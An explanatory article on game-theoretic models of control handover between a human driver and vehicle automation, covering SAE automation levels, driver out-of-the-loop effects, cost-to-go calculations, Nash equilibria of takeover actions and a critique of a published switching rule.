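# Who holds control in shared driving: game-theoretic models of takeover between a driver and an automated vehicle

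## Handing a vehicle between a driver and its automation

Some cars can drive themselves for part of a trip and need a human for the rest. A takeover is the transfer of control between the car's automation and the driver, in either direction. Suppose such a car is driving itself along a dual carriageway at 110 km/h while the person behind the wheel reads. The vehicle ahead moves into the left lane, revealing a stationary vehicle that blocks the right lane. The automation cannot handle this, so it sounds an alert. The driver has eight seconds to look up, understand the situation and act, while two faster cars approach from behind in the left lane.

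Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, put 118 people through this scene in a simulator and analysed the results of 113. Sixty-three avoided a crash, most by stopping or slowing right down and pulling out behind both fast cars, while 22 merged between them. The other 50 crashed, usually into the first fast car, which had entered the blind spot three seconds after the alert. The researchers chose a scene that had split drivers roughly in half in an earlier study, so the crash rate here does not estimate the rate on real roads.

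The alert is a takeover request, a signal from the party in control asking the other to take over, and the eight seconds are the time budget. The decisions in this scene include whether the automation should ask sooner, whether a driver who sees trouble coming should step in without waiting for a request, and who should propose giving the car back once the road clears. Game-theoretic models of takeover treat the driver and the automation as two players who face such choices at every time step, and are used to find which choices are consistent with each other.

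### Who has to watch the road

Who holds control depends on the kind of automation. The usual classification is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually called J3016. It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself wherever a typically skilled human could). Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in who must watch the road and who must be ready to take over.

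At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver supervises it constantly and steps in whenever necessary, even without a request. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within set conditions, such as dense traffic on a motorway. The person in the driver's seat need not supervise, but has to be receptive to a takeover request and act on it. SAE International gives the example of a traffic-jam feature that reaches a crash scene, cannot continue and asks the user to steer around it. A Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after such a request. At Level 4 nobody has to watch or respond, because the car can bring itself to a safe stop if the person inside ignores a takeover request.

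People do not always fill these expected roles. SAE International points out that a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. The car in the simulator was Level 3, so its occupants were doing nothing wrong by reading.

### Switching control and blending it

In that simulator one party drove at a time. Engineers call this switching. The alternative is blending, in which the vehicle receives a mixture of both parties' inputs. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the standard formula:

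steering = λ × driver's input + (1 − λ) × automation's input

The weight λ ranges from 0, where the automation has full control, to 1, where the driver does. If the driver's steering command is four degrees to the left, the automation's is one degree to the left and λ is 0.5, the wheels turn two and a half degrees to the left. Switching is the special case in which λ can only be 0 or 1, and the remaining question is when it changes from one to the other.

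Designers of blended systems often let the machine predict what the human is trying to do, and give the machine more weight when confidence in the prediction is high. Sandeep Banik and Naira Hovakimyan, who have built takeover games for shared control, object that the result depends heavily on the prediction and on the choice of blending rule, and that such rules carry no general guarantee of stability (*Flip Co-op*, 2025). *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) adds that blending requires human input at every time step, which is tiring over a long trip.

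Wang and colleagues, by contrast, see the abrupt transfer as the problem, and argue that blending avoids it by keeping the driver involved throughout. They cite experiments in which continuous force feedback through the controls worked better than an on-off switch between manual driving and supervision, and others in which it reduced distraction and workload. The better approach probably depends on the trip. Blending takes little away from a driver who intends to keep both hands on the wheel, but it defeats the purpose of automation for one who wants to read on the motorway.

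The dispute is partly about how much of the time a human has to take part. A human "in the loop" contributes continuously, while a human "on the loop" lets the automation work alone but may intervene. *Flip-Team* models the second arrangement, including the override, in which the human tries to take control without being asked to by the automation.

### Why a driver who has not been driving is slow to resume

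A driver can also be in a third condition, out of the loop. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, separate the three conditions by whether the driver has physical control and whether the driver is monitoring the situation. A driver in the loop does both, one on the loop only monitors, and one out of the loop has stopped monitoring. A Level 2 driver is supposed to be on the loop, but the standard allows a Level 3 driver to be out of it, reading a book for example. A model in which the human weighs costs at every time step therefore fits an attentive supervisor much better than a driver who is reading.

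To take back control, a driver has to notice and understand the request, look at the road, choose an action, carry it out and then steady the car. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) warns against judging this sequence by its speed, because a driver can grab the wheel quickly and still make a poor manoeuvre. Schnebelen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a harder secondary task did not change how fast drivers got their hands back to the wheel, but made the takeover worse. In their own study, drivers who avoided a collision remembered the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars better than those who did not, and the difference was statistically significant.

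Steering suffers in another way, because the eyes guide the hands in manual driving and that link breaks down when the hands have nothing to do. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues that compared automatic steering with manual driving in an obstacle-avoidance task. Drivers who had just taken over from the automation swerved further and left less time before a possible collision.

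Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, attribute the out-of-the-loop problem to complacency and to fading vigilance during long monitoring. A Level 2 driver, who watches without acting, can therefore drift out of the loop too.

The idea came to cars from aviation, where experiments in the 1970s and 1980s found that pilots removed from manual control were slower to detect changes in the aircraft's handling and recovered less well. Merat and colleagues thought in 2018 that the claim for cars went further than the evidence supported. The simulator collisions do not settle whether it holds for cars, because nobody in that study met the same obstacle while driving manually. Navarro's comparison with manual driving is better evidence. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) conclude from 100 articles, in *Towards Safe and Comfortable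 Vehicle Control Transitions*, that takeover times also vary a great deal between drivers and between situations.

A takeover game adds a takeover cost whenever the human or the automation acts to change who drives. In *Flip-Team*, this one term stands for mental load, the switching of attention and the risk of the transition.

### Players, actions and costs

A mathematical game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a cost for every combination of actions. Suppose the obstacle is now behind the car, the driver is at the wheel and the road ahead is easy. Each player can act or stay idle. In *Flip Co-op*, control passes from the driver to the automation only if the driver asks and the automation accepts in the same step. A transfer in which both parties act together is called a handoff.

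In an invented example, the rest of the trip carries a penalty of 10 if the driver keeps control and 4 if the automation takes over, and each player's action adds 1. The penalty could represent any mixture of effort, lane error and risk.

| | Automation stays idle | Automation acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver stays idle** | 10 | 11 |
| **Driver acts** | 11 | 6 |

The two players' choices together select a cell, and the cost in that cell applies to both. Since both want to minimize this shared cost, they are playing an identical-interest game. The lowest cost is 6, in the cell where they complete the handoff.

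A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The pair with cost 6 is an equilibrium, because the cost rises to 11 if either player backs out. The pair with cost 10 is also an equilibrium. If the automation is going to stay idle, a driver who asks for a handoff only raises the cost to 11, and the same is true of an automation that offers to drive while the driver says nothing. The two can therefore stay at 10 indefinitely, even though both would be better off at 6. Banik and Hovakimyan note in *Flip-Team* that when the players share one cost, the lowest-cost pair, called the team optimum, is always a Nash equilibrium. The table shows that a Nash equilibrium is not always the team optimum.

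If an attacker hijacks the automation and gains whatever the driver loses, the same costs define a zero-sum game, the kind from which the cooperative takeover models descend. No cell is stable any more. When both sides are idle, the driver's cost is 10, and the attacker can raise it to 11 by acting. The driver then acts too, which lowers it to 6. The attacker returns to idle, which raises it to 11, and the driver does the same, which brings it back to 10. The only equilibrium is for both sides to choose at random, each staying idle with probability 5/6, which gives the driver an expected cost of about 10.17.

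### Working out future costs from the end

The 10 and the 4 that went into the table covered the rest of the trip. Each is a cost-to-go, the expected total cost from the next step to the end of the horizon (the stretch of time the model looks ahead). It must be calculated backward from the last step, because that is the only step with no future to consider.

Suppose the automation is driving and two stretches remain, an open road followed by roadworks. Before each stretch, the driver and the automation can hand control to the driver. The penalty for doing so is larger just before the roadworks, because the driver would have to take over in a hurry. For now, assume the two decide jointly, so neither has to anticipate the other's choice.

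| Stretch | Cost if the automation drives | Cost if the driver drives | Price of bringing the driver in first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Roadworks | 9 | 3 | 7 |

The calculation starts at the roadworks. If the automation is still driving there, keeping it on costs 9 and bringing in the driver costs 7 + 3 = 10, so it is better to keep it on. If the driver is already in control, the roadworks cost 3.

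One step earlier, on the open road, the cost-to-go is 1 + 9 = 10 with the automation in control and 2 + 3 = 5 with the driver in control. The difference, called the cost gap, is 5, which exceeds the price of 3. The driver should therefore take over now, on the easy stretch, for a total of 5 + 3 = 8.

A driver who considered only the open road would compare a penalty of 1 with one of 3 + 2 = 5 and leave the automation on. At the roadworks, the same driver would find the penalty for a takeover too high and end up with a total penalty of 10.

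The definition uses an expected value to account for chance. If the driver responded to only four requests in five on the open road, asking would have an expected cost of 3 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 9, still less than 10. The method also saves much computation on longer horizons. With two possible drivers at each of 40 steps, there are about a trillion sequences, but if only who was driving mattered, a backward pass would need just 80 comparisons, one for each possible driver at each step.

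### What a game adds to a fixed switching rule

A simpler design would hand over control whenever a measurement, such as the car's distance from the lane centre, crosses a threshold. Existing schemes switch control according to task demands, communication delays, the operator's workload, trust or safety thresholds. Banik and Hovakimyan call these schemes heuristic, meaning they may work well but are not derived from an analysis of what both parties should do.

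In a takeover game, the decision depends on the cost-to-go under each driver, so it accounts for roadworks ahead even when the current road is easy. It also depends on the cost of switching. In *Flip-Team*, control changes hands only when the gap between the drivers' costs is large enough to outweigh the switching cost, which keeps the car from passing back and forth over small differences. Each player's best action also depends on what the other will do, since an unanswered request incurs a cost without changing who drives.

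Only the last of these needs a game. A single planner who controlled both parties could also look ahead and count switching costs, and Banik and Hovakimyan acknowledge that their shared-cost game is strategically equivalent to a joint planning problem, a multi-agent Markov decision process. They keep the language of games because it yields thresholds that a designer can read, and because it extends to players who know different things. The first reason is not very strong, since a planner doing the same backward calculation would arrive at the same thresholds. The second is better, because in a real car no single planner can choose the cell with the 6 for both the driver and the automation, and a driver who has just looked up from a book does not know what the automation knows about the road.

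## The rules that decide who drives next: idle, request and override

The cost table in the previous section covered one moment, with the driver at the wheel. A full takeover game also needs rules for when the automation is driving, and a way to carry the result of one step into the next. Banik and Hovakimyan published such rules in *Flip Co-op* in September 2025 and used them again in *Flip-Team* in August 2026. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) applies them to a small drone that a human and an autopilot take turns flying.

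### What the model keeps track of

At every step the model records the vehicle state, x, and the control state. The vehicle state is a set of numbers describing the vehicle's position and motion. The control state is H when the human is driving and A when the automation is. In the lane-keeping example in *Flip-Team*, x consists of the car's distance from the lane centre and the angle between the car and the lane. The car travels at 15 metres per second, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds.

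The human and the automation steer differently, so each has its own equation that gives the next x from the current one. In the lane-keeping example, both steer back towards the centre in proportion to the error, but the human does so more sharply. If the car is half a metre off centre and pointing straight ahead, the human's first correction turns it by 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) and the automation's by 0.025 radians (about 1.4 degrees). Banik and Hovakimyan chose these values to represent an aggressive human and a cautious machine, and did not measure them from drivers.

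Each player then either stays idle, which the papers write as 0, or acts, which they write as 1. The two players' actions together determine the next control state, and whoever has control in that state steers the car during the same step.

### The eight cases

With two control states and two actions for each player, there are eight cases.

| Driving now | Human | Automation | Driving next | What happened |
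|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (H) | Idle | Idle | Human | Nothing changes |
| Human (H) | Idle | Acts | Human | The automation tries to take over and fails |
| Human (H) | Acts | Idle | Human | The human's request goes unanswered |
| Human (H) | Acts | Acts | Automation | Handoff |
| Automation (A) | Idle | Idle | Automation | Nothing changes |
| Automation (A) | Idle | Acts | Automation | The automation's request goes unanswered |
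| Automation (A) | Acts | Idle | Human with probability p, otherwise automation | Override attempt |
| Automation (A) | Acts | Acts | Human | Handoff |

A party that plays 1 while in control is making a takeover request, which asks the other party to drive, while a party that plays 1 when the other is in control is trying to take over. Neither has a separate action for refusing, so the model treats a driver who ignores the automation's request the same as one who never noticed it, because both play 0.

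The whole table fits into two short formulas. Let y be 1 if the human acts and 0 otherwise, and let z be the same for the automation. The probability that the human drives next is

- 1 − yz, if the human is driving now
- y × (p + (1 − p)z), if the automation is driving now

Under the second formula, a human who does nothing never receives control. A human who acts alone receives it with probability p, or with probability 1 if the automation makes a request at the same time. *Flip-Team* treats p as the chance that an override attempt succeeds, while the drone paper treats it as the human's propensity to intervene.

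The rules favour the human. If the automation acts alone while the human is driving, it never gains control, however large the benefit would be. A human who acts alone while the automation is driving gains control with probability p. Banik and Hovakimyan intend this to match current shared-control systems, in which the human has the higher authority. Their statement that the human can take over whatever the automation does is strictly true only when p equals 1. When p is 0.6, four in ten override attempts leave the automation driving.

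The human's authority is also limited because they cannot force the automation to drive. Whoever has control keeps it until the other party acts, so the car always has a driver, and the automation keeps driving if its requests go unanswered. A real Level 3 car would eventually perform a minimal risk manoeuvre instead.

Real rules contain a similar asymmetry. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without driver input. Such a system may activate only when the driver deliberately switches it on and several conditions hold, including a fastened seat belt, a suitable road and a successful self-check. This is close to a handoff from H to A. In the other direction, the driver can override the system without a request by steering with enough force for long enough. The system may still reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the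 input is about to cause a collision, which would count as a failed override in the takeover game.

### Where the rules came from

The control state comes from an earlier game about cyberattacks. In *FlipDyn*, Banik and Bopardikar (2022) modelled a defender and an attacker who compete for control of a physical system, such as industrial equipment. They took the idea from FlipIt, a cybersecurity game in which two players repeatedly seize a shared resource by stealth. The resource in FlipIt does not change over time, whereas the system in *FlipDyn* changes in a way that depends on who controls it.

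The two players in *FlipDyn* have equal authority. Either one is certain to gain control by acting while the other is idle. If both act at once, their actions cancel and control does not change. In a sample run, the attacker takes control at step 5 while the defender is idle. Both act at step 7, so the attacker keeps control until the defender regains it at step 9.

The cooperative games changed both rules. Simultaneous actions now transfer control, because one party is offering it and the other is accepting. An action by one party alone no longer guarantees a transfer, since the automation always fails when it acts alone and the human succeeds only with probability p. These changes make sense for a car because when a driver reaches for the wheel just as the automation requests help, both actions serve the same goal, unlike the simultaneous moves of two opponents.

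### What the two players pay

Both players try to minimize the same total cost. Over a horizon of L steps it is

total cost = expected value of [ sum over steps 1 to L of ( g + y × h + z × a ) + terminal cost ]

The running cost g depends on the vehicle state and on who is driving. In a car, it could combine the distance from the lane centre, energy use and the driver's effort. The same half-metre error can therefore have a higher running cost when the human is driving than when the automation is. This happens in the lane-keeping example because precise steering takes mental effort.

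The takeover costs are h for the human and a for the automation. Both can vary with the vehicle state, so a designer could set them higher in a bend than on a straight. For the human, h could represent the effort of putting down a book and working out what the traffic is doing. The meaning of a is less obvious, since making a request is no burden to a machine. It could represent the way a needless alert makes drivers less likely to respond to later ones. Liang and colleagues cite research in which drivers could mistake early requests for false alarms, which is dangerous if they then decide not to respond. A fixed cost at the moment of the request represents this only crudely, because the harm comes later, when the driver ignores an alert that matters.

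*Flip-Team* also suggests that the takeover costs could represent the risk of the transition, but the formula doesn't fit that interpretation well. A failed override still incurs h and an unanswered request still incurs a, even though no transition takes place. In a given vehicle state, h is also the same whether the driver hands the car to the automation or takes it back, although pressing a button to switch the automation on is surely easier than resuming control after ten minutes of reading. Letting h depend on the control state would fix this without changing the rest of the model.

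The terminal cost depends on where the vehicle is after the last step and who is driving it. It must account for everything beyond the horizon, which in the lane-keeping example is 30 steps, or three seconds. If a motorway exit that the automation cannot handle lies just past the horizon, the designer can assign a large terminal cost to ending in state A.

Staying idle has no cost of its own, but it can still raise a player's total cost because it affects who drives next and therefore every later running cost. The cost-to-go includes these later costs. All costs in the model are zero or positive, so no action brings a reward in itself.

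### Four steps through the rules

Suppose the automation is driving through roadworks with faint lane markings. In this invented example, the running cost is 4 per step when the automation drives and 2 when the human drives. The human's takeover cost h is 3 and the automation's takeover cost a is 1. The terminal cost is 4 if the automation is driving at the end and 2 if the human is.

| Step | Driving at the start | Human | Automation | Driving next | Cost of the step |
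|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automation | Idle | Acts | Automation | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| 2 | Automation | Acts | Idle | Automation (override fails) | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| 3 | Automation | Acts | Acts | Human | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 |
| 4 | Human | Idle | Acts | Human | 2 + 1 = 3 |

At step 1 the automation requests a takeover, but the driver does not respond. At step 2 the driver tries to take over after the automation has stopped requesting, and the attempt fails. At step 3 both act at once, and the driver gains control. At step 4 the automation plays action 1 again, but because the driver is now in control, this action counts as an attempt to take over. The driver is idle and keeps control. Adding the terminal cost of 2 brings the total cost to 25.

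The running cost at step 3 is still 4, even though the driver steers during that step, because the formula sets it by who had control when the step began. With steps of a tenth of a second, this makes little difference.

The badly coordinated sequence in the table is worse than either of two alternatives. If the driver had answered the first request and both players had then stayed idle, the total would have been 8 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 16. If both had stayed idle from the start, it would have been 20, even though there would have been no takeover costs.

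If the override at step 2 had succeeded, the handoff at step 3 would have been unnecessary and the total cost would have been 19 instead of 25. If the probability p that an override succeeds is 0.6, the expected cost of this pattern of play is 0.6 × 19 + 0.4 × 25 = 21.4. The players compare these expected costs when they choose their actions.

### What the model assumes

The model assumes that both players see the vehicle state and the control state, and that both know the costs and p. These assumptions again suit an attentive supervisor better than a driver who is reading. Banik and Hovakimyan list games with private information as future work. *Shared Autonomy*, their summary of a demonstration, describes a version that learns the expected costs from interaction data when the costs or the vehicle's equations are unknown. Learning the costs this way could help the designer of the automation,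 but it would not tell a distracted driver what is on the road.

In the game, only one party drives at a time, so it has no control state for cases in real cars where control is split between driver and automation. Under the United Nations regulation, a driver who brakes harder than the system overrides its control of the speed, but braking switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the steering wheel. With hands off the wheel, the driver can be braking while the automation still steers and issues a takeover request.

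A transfer also finishes within one step, which is hard to reconcile with how long drivers take. Liang and colleagues calculate a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and cite an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases in the research literature. At a tenth of a second per step, 2.72 seconds is about 27 steps, nearly the whole horizon of the lane-keeping example, and the car would travel about 41 metres in that time.

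The game can represent this delay only as a choice by the driver to stay idle for 27 steps and then act. If the automation keeps repeating its request during those steps, each repetition adds another a. A low p cannot represent the delay either, because takeover time is measured from the automation's request, and p has no effect while the automation is requesting a takeover. Longer steps would make a one-step transfer more realistic but would be too coarse for steering.

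Finally, the cooperative games, like *FlipDyn*, assume that the designer fixes both parties' steering laws in advance. The players choose who drives but not how that party steers. In the lane-keeping example, a human who has just taken over therefore steers exactly like one who has been driving for an hour. Navarro's obstacle-avoidance experiment found that steering does differ just after a takeover. A designer could add the time since the last takeover to the vehicle state and let the human's steering depend on it, but neither *Flip Co-op* nor *Flip-Team* does so.

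## Which takeover actions are in equilibrium at each step

At each step, the two players choose one of four pairs of actions: both stay idle, only the human acts, only the automation acts, or both act. The backward calculation already gives the expected cost of all later steps, so finding the best pair requires comparing four numbers.

Let vH be the cost-to-go if the human drives next and vA the cost-to-go if the automation does. Whoever drives next also steers during the current step, so vH and vA reflect the different positions in which the two would leave the car. The cost gap D = vA − vH is positive when the cost-to-go is lower with the human driving next and negative when it is lower with the automation. The running cost of the current step is the same for all four action pairs, so it does not affect the comparison.

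### The four costs in each control state

When the human is driving (state H), the costs are as follows.

| | Automation idle | Automation acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Human idle** | vH | vH + a |
| **Human acts** | vH + h | vA + h + a |

Only the bottom right entry contains vA, because only a handoff can give control to the automation. The opening example of a driver on an easy road used a table of this kind, with vH = 10, vA = 4 and both takeover costs equal to 1.

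When the automation is driving (state A), the human can also gain control alone.

| | Automation idle | Automation acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Human idle** | vA | vA + a |
| **Human acts** | vA − pD + h | vA − D + h + a |

The bottom left entry is the override, which leads to vH with probability p and to vA with probability 1 − p. The attempt adds h whether or not it succeeds, so the entry is p × vH + (1 − p) × vA + h. Substituting vA − D for vH gives vA − pD + h. In the bottom right entry, the handoff is certain to succeed, so the full gap D is subtracted.

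One of the numerical examples in Banik and Hovakimyan's *Flip-Team* has h = 0.35 and a = 0.2. Suppose the automation is driving and D is 0.6. Measured from the cost of both staying idle, the four pairs then cost:

| Pair of actions | If p = 0.4 | If p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both idle | 0 | 0 |
| Automation requests alone | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Human overrides | +0.11 | −0.13 |
| Handoff | −0.05 | −0.05 |

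If the override is reliable, the driver should take control directly. Otherwise, the driver and the vehicle should complete a handoff, although it saves very little.

### The cheapest pair

When the human is driving, handing control to the automation costs h + a and saves −D, so the pair should do it when −D is at least h + a. With the costs above, the cost of automated driving must be at least 0.55 lower than that of human driving.

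When the automation is driving, it helps to think of the two takeover costs as separate purchases. By paying h, the human buys a chance p of closing the gap, which is worth pD. If the automation then adds a request for a further a, it raises the chance of success from p to 1, which is worth another (1 − p)D. Three boundaries follow:

- An override beats idling when D is above h/p.
- A handoff beats an override when D is above a/(1 − p).
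- A handoff beats idling when D is above h + a.

The order of these boundaries depends on p. When p is at least h/(h + a), which is about 0.64 in the example, h/p is the lowest boundary and a/(1 − p) is the highest. The pair should then stay idle when D is below h/p, rely on the human's override when D is between h/p and a/(1 − p), and hand off when D is above a/(1 − p). At p = 0.8, these two boundaries are 0.44 and 1.0.

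If p is smaller than h/(h + a), the order reverses and the override is never the best choice. Any gap big enough to justify an attempt by the human alone is more than big enough to justify a request as well. The pair should go straight from idling to a handoff at D = h + a, a threshold that does not depend on p.

Both cases fit in one line. The lowest cost in state A is

vA + the smallest of 0, h − pD and h + a − D

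and the human should first act when D reaches the smaller of h/p and h + a. At p = 0.4, control therefore stays wherever it is for any gap between −0.55 and 0.55. A more reliable override narrows this band on one side only, to between −0.55 and 0.44 at p = 0.8, because p has no effect when the human is handing the car to the automation.

### The pairs that neither player would leave

If the driver and the automated vehicle could decide together, they would choose the pair of actions with the lowest cost. A Nash equilibrium only requires that neither can do better by changing its own action alone. Checking a cell in a four-cell table therefore means comparing it with the other cell in its row and the other cell in its column, but not with the one diagonally opposite.

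Assume that both takeover costs, h for the human and a for the automation, are above zero. In state H, staying idle is always an equilibrium, because a player who acts alone adds its takeover cost without changing who has control. A handoff, in which both players act, is also an equilibrium when −D is at least as large as the larger of h and a. Otherwise, at least one player would do better to stay idle. It is never an equilibrium for only one player to act, because that player could save its takeover cost by staying idle.

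So when the human is driving, both players can stay idle even though both would prefer a handoff, which is a coordination failure. This can happen however large the automation's advantage is, whether 6, as in the opening example, or 600.

In state A the human has some power to act alone, which changes the equilibria. Both staying idle is an equilibrium only when pD is at most h. An override is an equilibrium when D lies between h/p and a/(1 − p), and a handoff is one when D is at least as large as both h and a/(1 − p). A request that the driver ignores is never an equilibrium.

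If p is above h/(h + a), these ranges meet only at their end points, so for almost every gap there is a single equilibrium and it is the cheapest pair. Coordination failure is impossible. If p is below h/(h + a), two of the ranges overlap. This is the result for h = 0.35, a = 0.2 and p = 0.4:

| Cost gap D | Equilibria | Cheapest pair |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | Both idle | Both idle |
| 0.35 to 0.55 | Both idle, handoff | Both idle |
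| 0.55 to 0.875 | Both idle, handoff | Handoff |
| Above 0.875 | Handoff | Handoff |

In the third row, the automation can keep driving even though a coordinated takeover would lower the expected cost. At D = 0.6, acting together would lower it by 0.05, but a driver who tries to take over alone raises it by 0.11, and an automation that requests a takeover alone raises it by 0.2.

The second row shows the opposite mistake, an unnecessary handoff. At D = 0.4, the cost of a handoff is 0.15 higher than the cost of leaving the automation on. The difference rises to 0.2 if the automation requests a handoff and the driver ignores it, and to 0.19 if the driver reaches for the wheel and the automation withholds the request. The handoff is therefore an equilibrium, because neither the driver nor the automation can lower the cost by changing only its own action.

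This also happens in games outside driving. UC Santa Barbara's lecture notes *Congestion and Potential Games* give a three-by-three example of a game with a common payoff and two equilibria, one worth 9 to each player and the other worth 4. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses an older term from team theory, "person-by-person optimality", for what an equilibrium achieves in such a game, and describes it as a weaker concept than a team optimum. The two are guaranteed to coincide only under further conditions, which involve convexity among other properties. Convexity roughly means that the cost surface is a single bowl. On such a surface, two people who each control one variable can often reach the bottom in small steps. A takeover action is either 0 or 1, so small steps are impossible, and the route from both idle to a handoff passes through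 a cell that is worse than the starting point.

### How sure each side must be of the other

At D = 0.6 and p = 0.4, a driver who is certain that the automation will stay idle should stay idle too, and one who is certain of a request should act. In between there is a probability at which the driver should switch. Call the probability of a request q. Acting has the lower expected cost when

q ≥ (h − pD) / ((1 − p)D)

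which comes to 0.11/0.36, or about 31%. The corresponding condition for the automation is that the driver must act with a probability of at least a/((1 − p)D), which is 0.2/0.36, or about 56%. The automation needs to be surer than the driver because its request is worthless without a response, while the driver's attempt may succeed anyway. Both requirements relax as the stakes rise. At D = 0.8 they fall to about 6% and 42%.

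Experience does not necessarily lead the driver and the automation to the better equilibrium. In fictitious play, a learning rule described in the UC Santa Barbara lecture notes, each player counts how often the other has chosen each action and chooses the best response to those frequencies. In a class of games that includes those with a shared cost, the frequencies settle at a Nash equilibrium, though it need not be the best one. If the driver and the automation both began by staying idle, each would see that the other had never acted, and both would stay idle as long as D remained between 0.55 and 0.875.

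It does help if either the driver or the automation acts first. Suppose the driver hears the request before deciding. The automation has already incurred its cost of 0.2, so the driver compares a total cost of 0.2 for ignoring the request with −0.05 for answering it. An attentive driver answers whenever D is at least h. If the automation can count on this, it should make a request whenever D is at least h + a, and the two then choose the pair of actions with the lowest total cost.

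In a real takeover request, the alert sounds and then the driver reacts. In the takeover games, however, both players choose at the same time, and the state at the next step records only the vehicle's motion and who is driving. Because the state doesn't record an unanswered request, the driver cannot respond to it one step later.

Craig Boutilier proposed a general remedy in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*. He enlarges the state to include the state of whatever mechanism the agents use to coordinate, then runs the backward calculation on the enlarged state. For a car, the addition could be a single yes-or-no entry that records whether a request is still open. A driver who acted while the request was open would be certain to gain control, and the automation would incur a once instead of at every step of a slow response.

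Lowering a, the automation's penalty for making a request, would have a similar effect. If a were zero, the automation would lose nothing by making a request whenever it might be useful, and a driver who expected this would respond once D reached h. Both staying idle would still be an equilibrium, but only because the automation would be indifferent between asking and not asking. However, a may represent a real effect, such as drivers tuning out frequent alerts, which a designer cannot remove by setting a to zero in the model.

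### Checking the published rule

The comparisons above disprove the 2025 claim in *Flip Co-op* that its takeover rule is the unique Nash equilibrium in each control state. State H has two equilibria whenever −D is at least as large as both takeover costs, and state A can have two whenever p is below h/(h + a). The proof in *Flip Co-op* allows that both players idling might be a "non-admissible" equilibrium, meaning that another equilibrium is better for both players, but the theorem statement omits this possibility.

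*Flip-Team* dropped the word "unique" in 2026 and calls the same pairs the optimal switching policies. But the conditions attached to the pairs did not change, and in state A those conditions do not always identify the team optimum.

The published rule for state A is to leave the automation driving while D is below h/p, to have the human override while D is between h/p and a/(1 − p), and to hand off otherwise. The plain-language explanation in Banik and Hovakimyan's drone paper confirms this reading of the formula. When p is at least h/(h + a), the rule matches the boundaries derived above. When p is smaller, no D lies between h/p and a/(1 − p), so the rule switches directly from leaving the automation driving to handing off at h/p, when it should switch at h + a.

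The earlier numbers provide a counterexample. With h = 0.35, a = 0.2 and p = 0.4, h/p is 0.875. At D = 0.6 the rule therefore leaves both players idle, at a cost of vA. A handoff costs vA − 0.6 + 0.35 + 0.2 = vA − 0.05. This is a direct calculation from the four entries in the published table, and it does not depend on how the car moves or how either party steers. (The typeset formula could also be read as requiring D to be at most a/(1 − p) before both stay idle. That would put the boundary at 0.33, where a handoff costs 0.22 more than idling, so the rule would still be wrong.)

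The error comes from the proof, which compares each pair of actions only with pairs that differ in one player's action. These comparisons test whether a pair is an equilibrium, but finding the pair with the lowest cost also requires comparing a handoff with both players staying idle. Those two pairs are in diagonally opposite cells because they differ in both players' actions.

The rule in *Flip Co-op* always selects an equilibrium, because both players idling is an equilibrium for every gap below h/p. The paper was wrong only in calling that equilibrium unique. The new wording in *Flip-Team* corrects this but introduces another mistake. It makes the stronger claim that the rule selects the lowest-cost pair of actions, which is false when p is small.

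The repair is easy because Banik and Hovakimyan define the value of each table as its smallest entry before stating the theorem. Software will be right if it looks up that entry at every step instead of implementing the theorem's conditions, which may give the wrong action. Their demonstration summary, *Shared Autonomy*, describes a simpler rule in which control passes to the human when the automation's expected cost exceeds the human's by more than the switching penalty. If that penalty is h + a, this rule is correct for small p.

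The effect of the error depends on p. In the lane-keeping example, h is always twice a, so the critical value of p is 2/3, close to the 0.6 used in the example. For a car half a metre off centre and pointing straight ahead, h is 0.1 and a is 0.05, and the rule requires a gap of 0.167, slightly more than the 0.15 needed. At p = 0.1, with the earlier costs of 0.35 and 0.2, the rule requires a gap of 3.5 when only 0.55 is needed. At D = 3 it therefore leaves the automation driving even though a handoff would save 2.45. The theorem's formula for the cost-to-go uses the same conditions, so an error at one step also affects the values for earlier steps.

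Banik and Hovakimyan's description of the best policy in their drone example also cannot be right for the first nine steps. They say that, under automatic control, the human keeps trying to override through the early and middle parts of the flight while the automation stays idle. But the takeover costs are in the ratio 0.3 to 0.2, so by a threshold they derive in the same paper, an override can be the best choice only if p is at least 0.6. They set p to 0.3 for the first nine steps, and at that value any gap that would make an override better than idling would make a handoff better still.

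### What a joint planner would miss

Banik and Hovakimyan treat their game as equivalent to a multi-agent Markov decision process, in which several agents make repeated choices. At each step, each agent chooses one part of a joint action. The cost of that action and the probability of each possible next state depend only on the current state and the joint action. In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, Boutilier uses this model as a general framework for studying how far methods designed for one decision-maker extend to several.

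In the takeover game, the equivalence means a planner could treat the four pairs as actions of a single agent and choose the one with the lowest cost at each step. This gives the lowest possible cost and the policies that achieve it. It does not identify the other equilibria, because a planner who controls both parties can switch directly from both being idle to a handoff.

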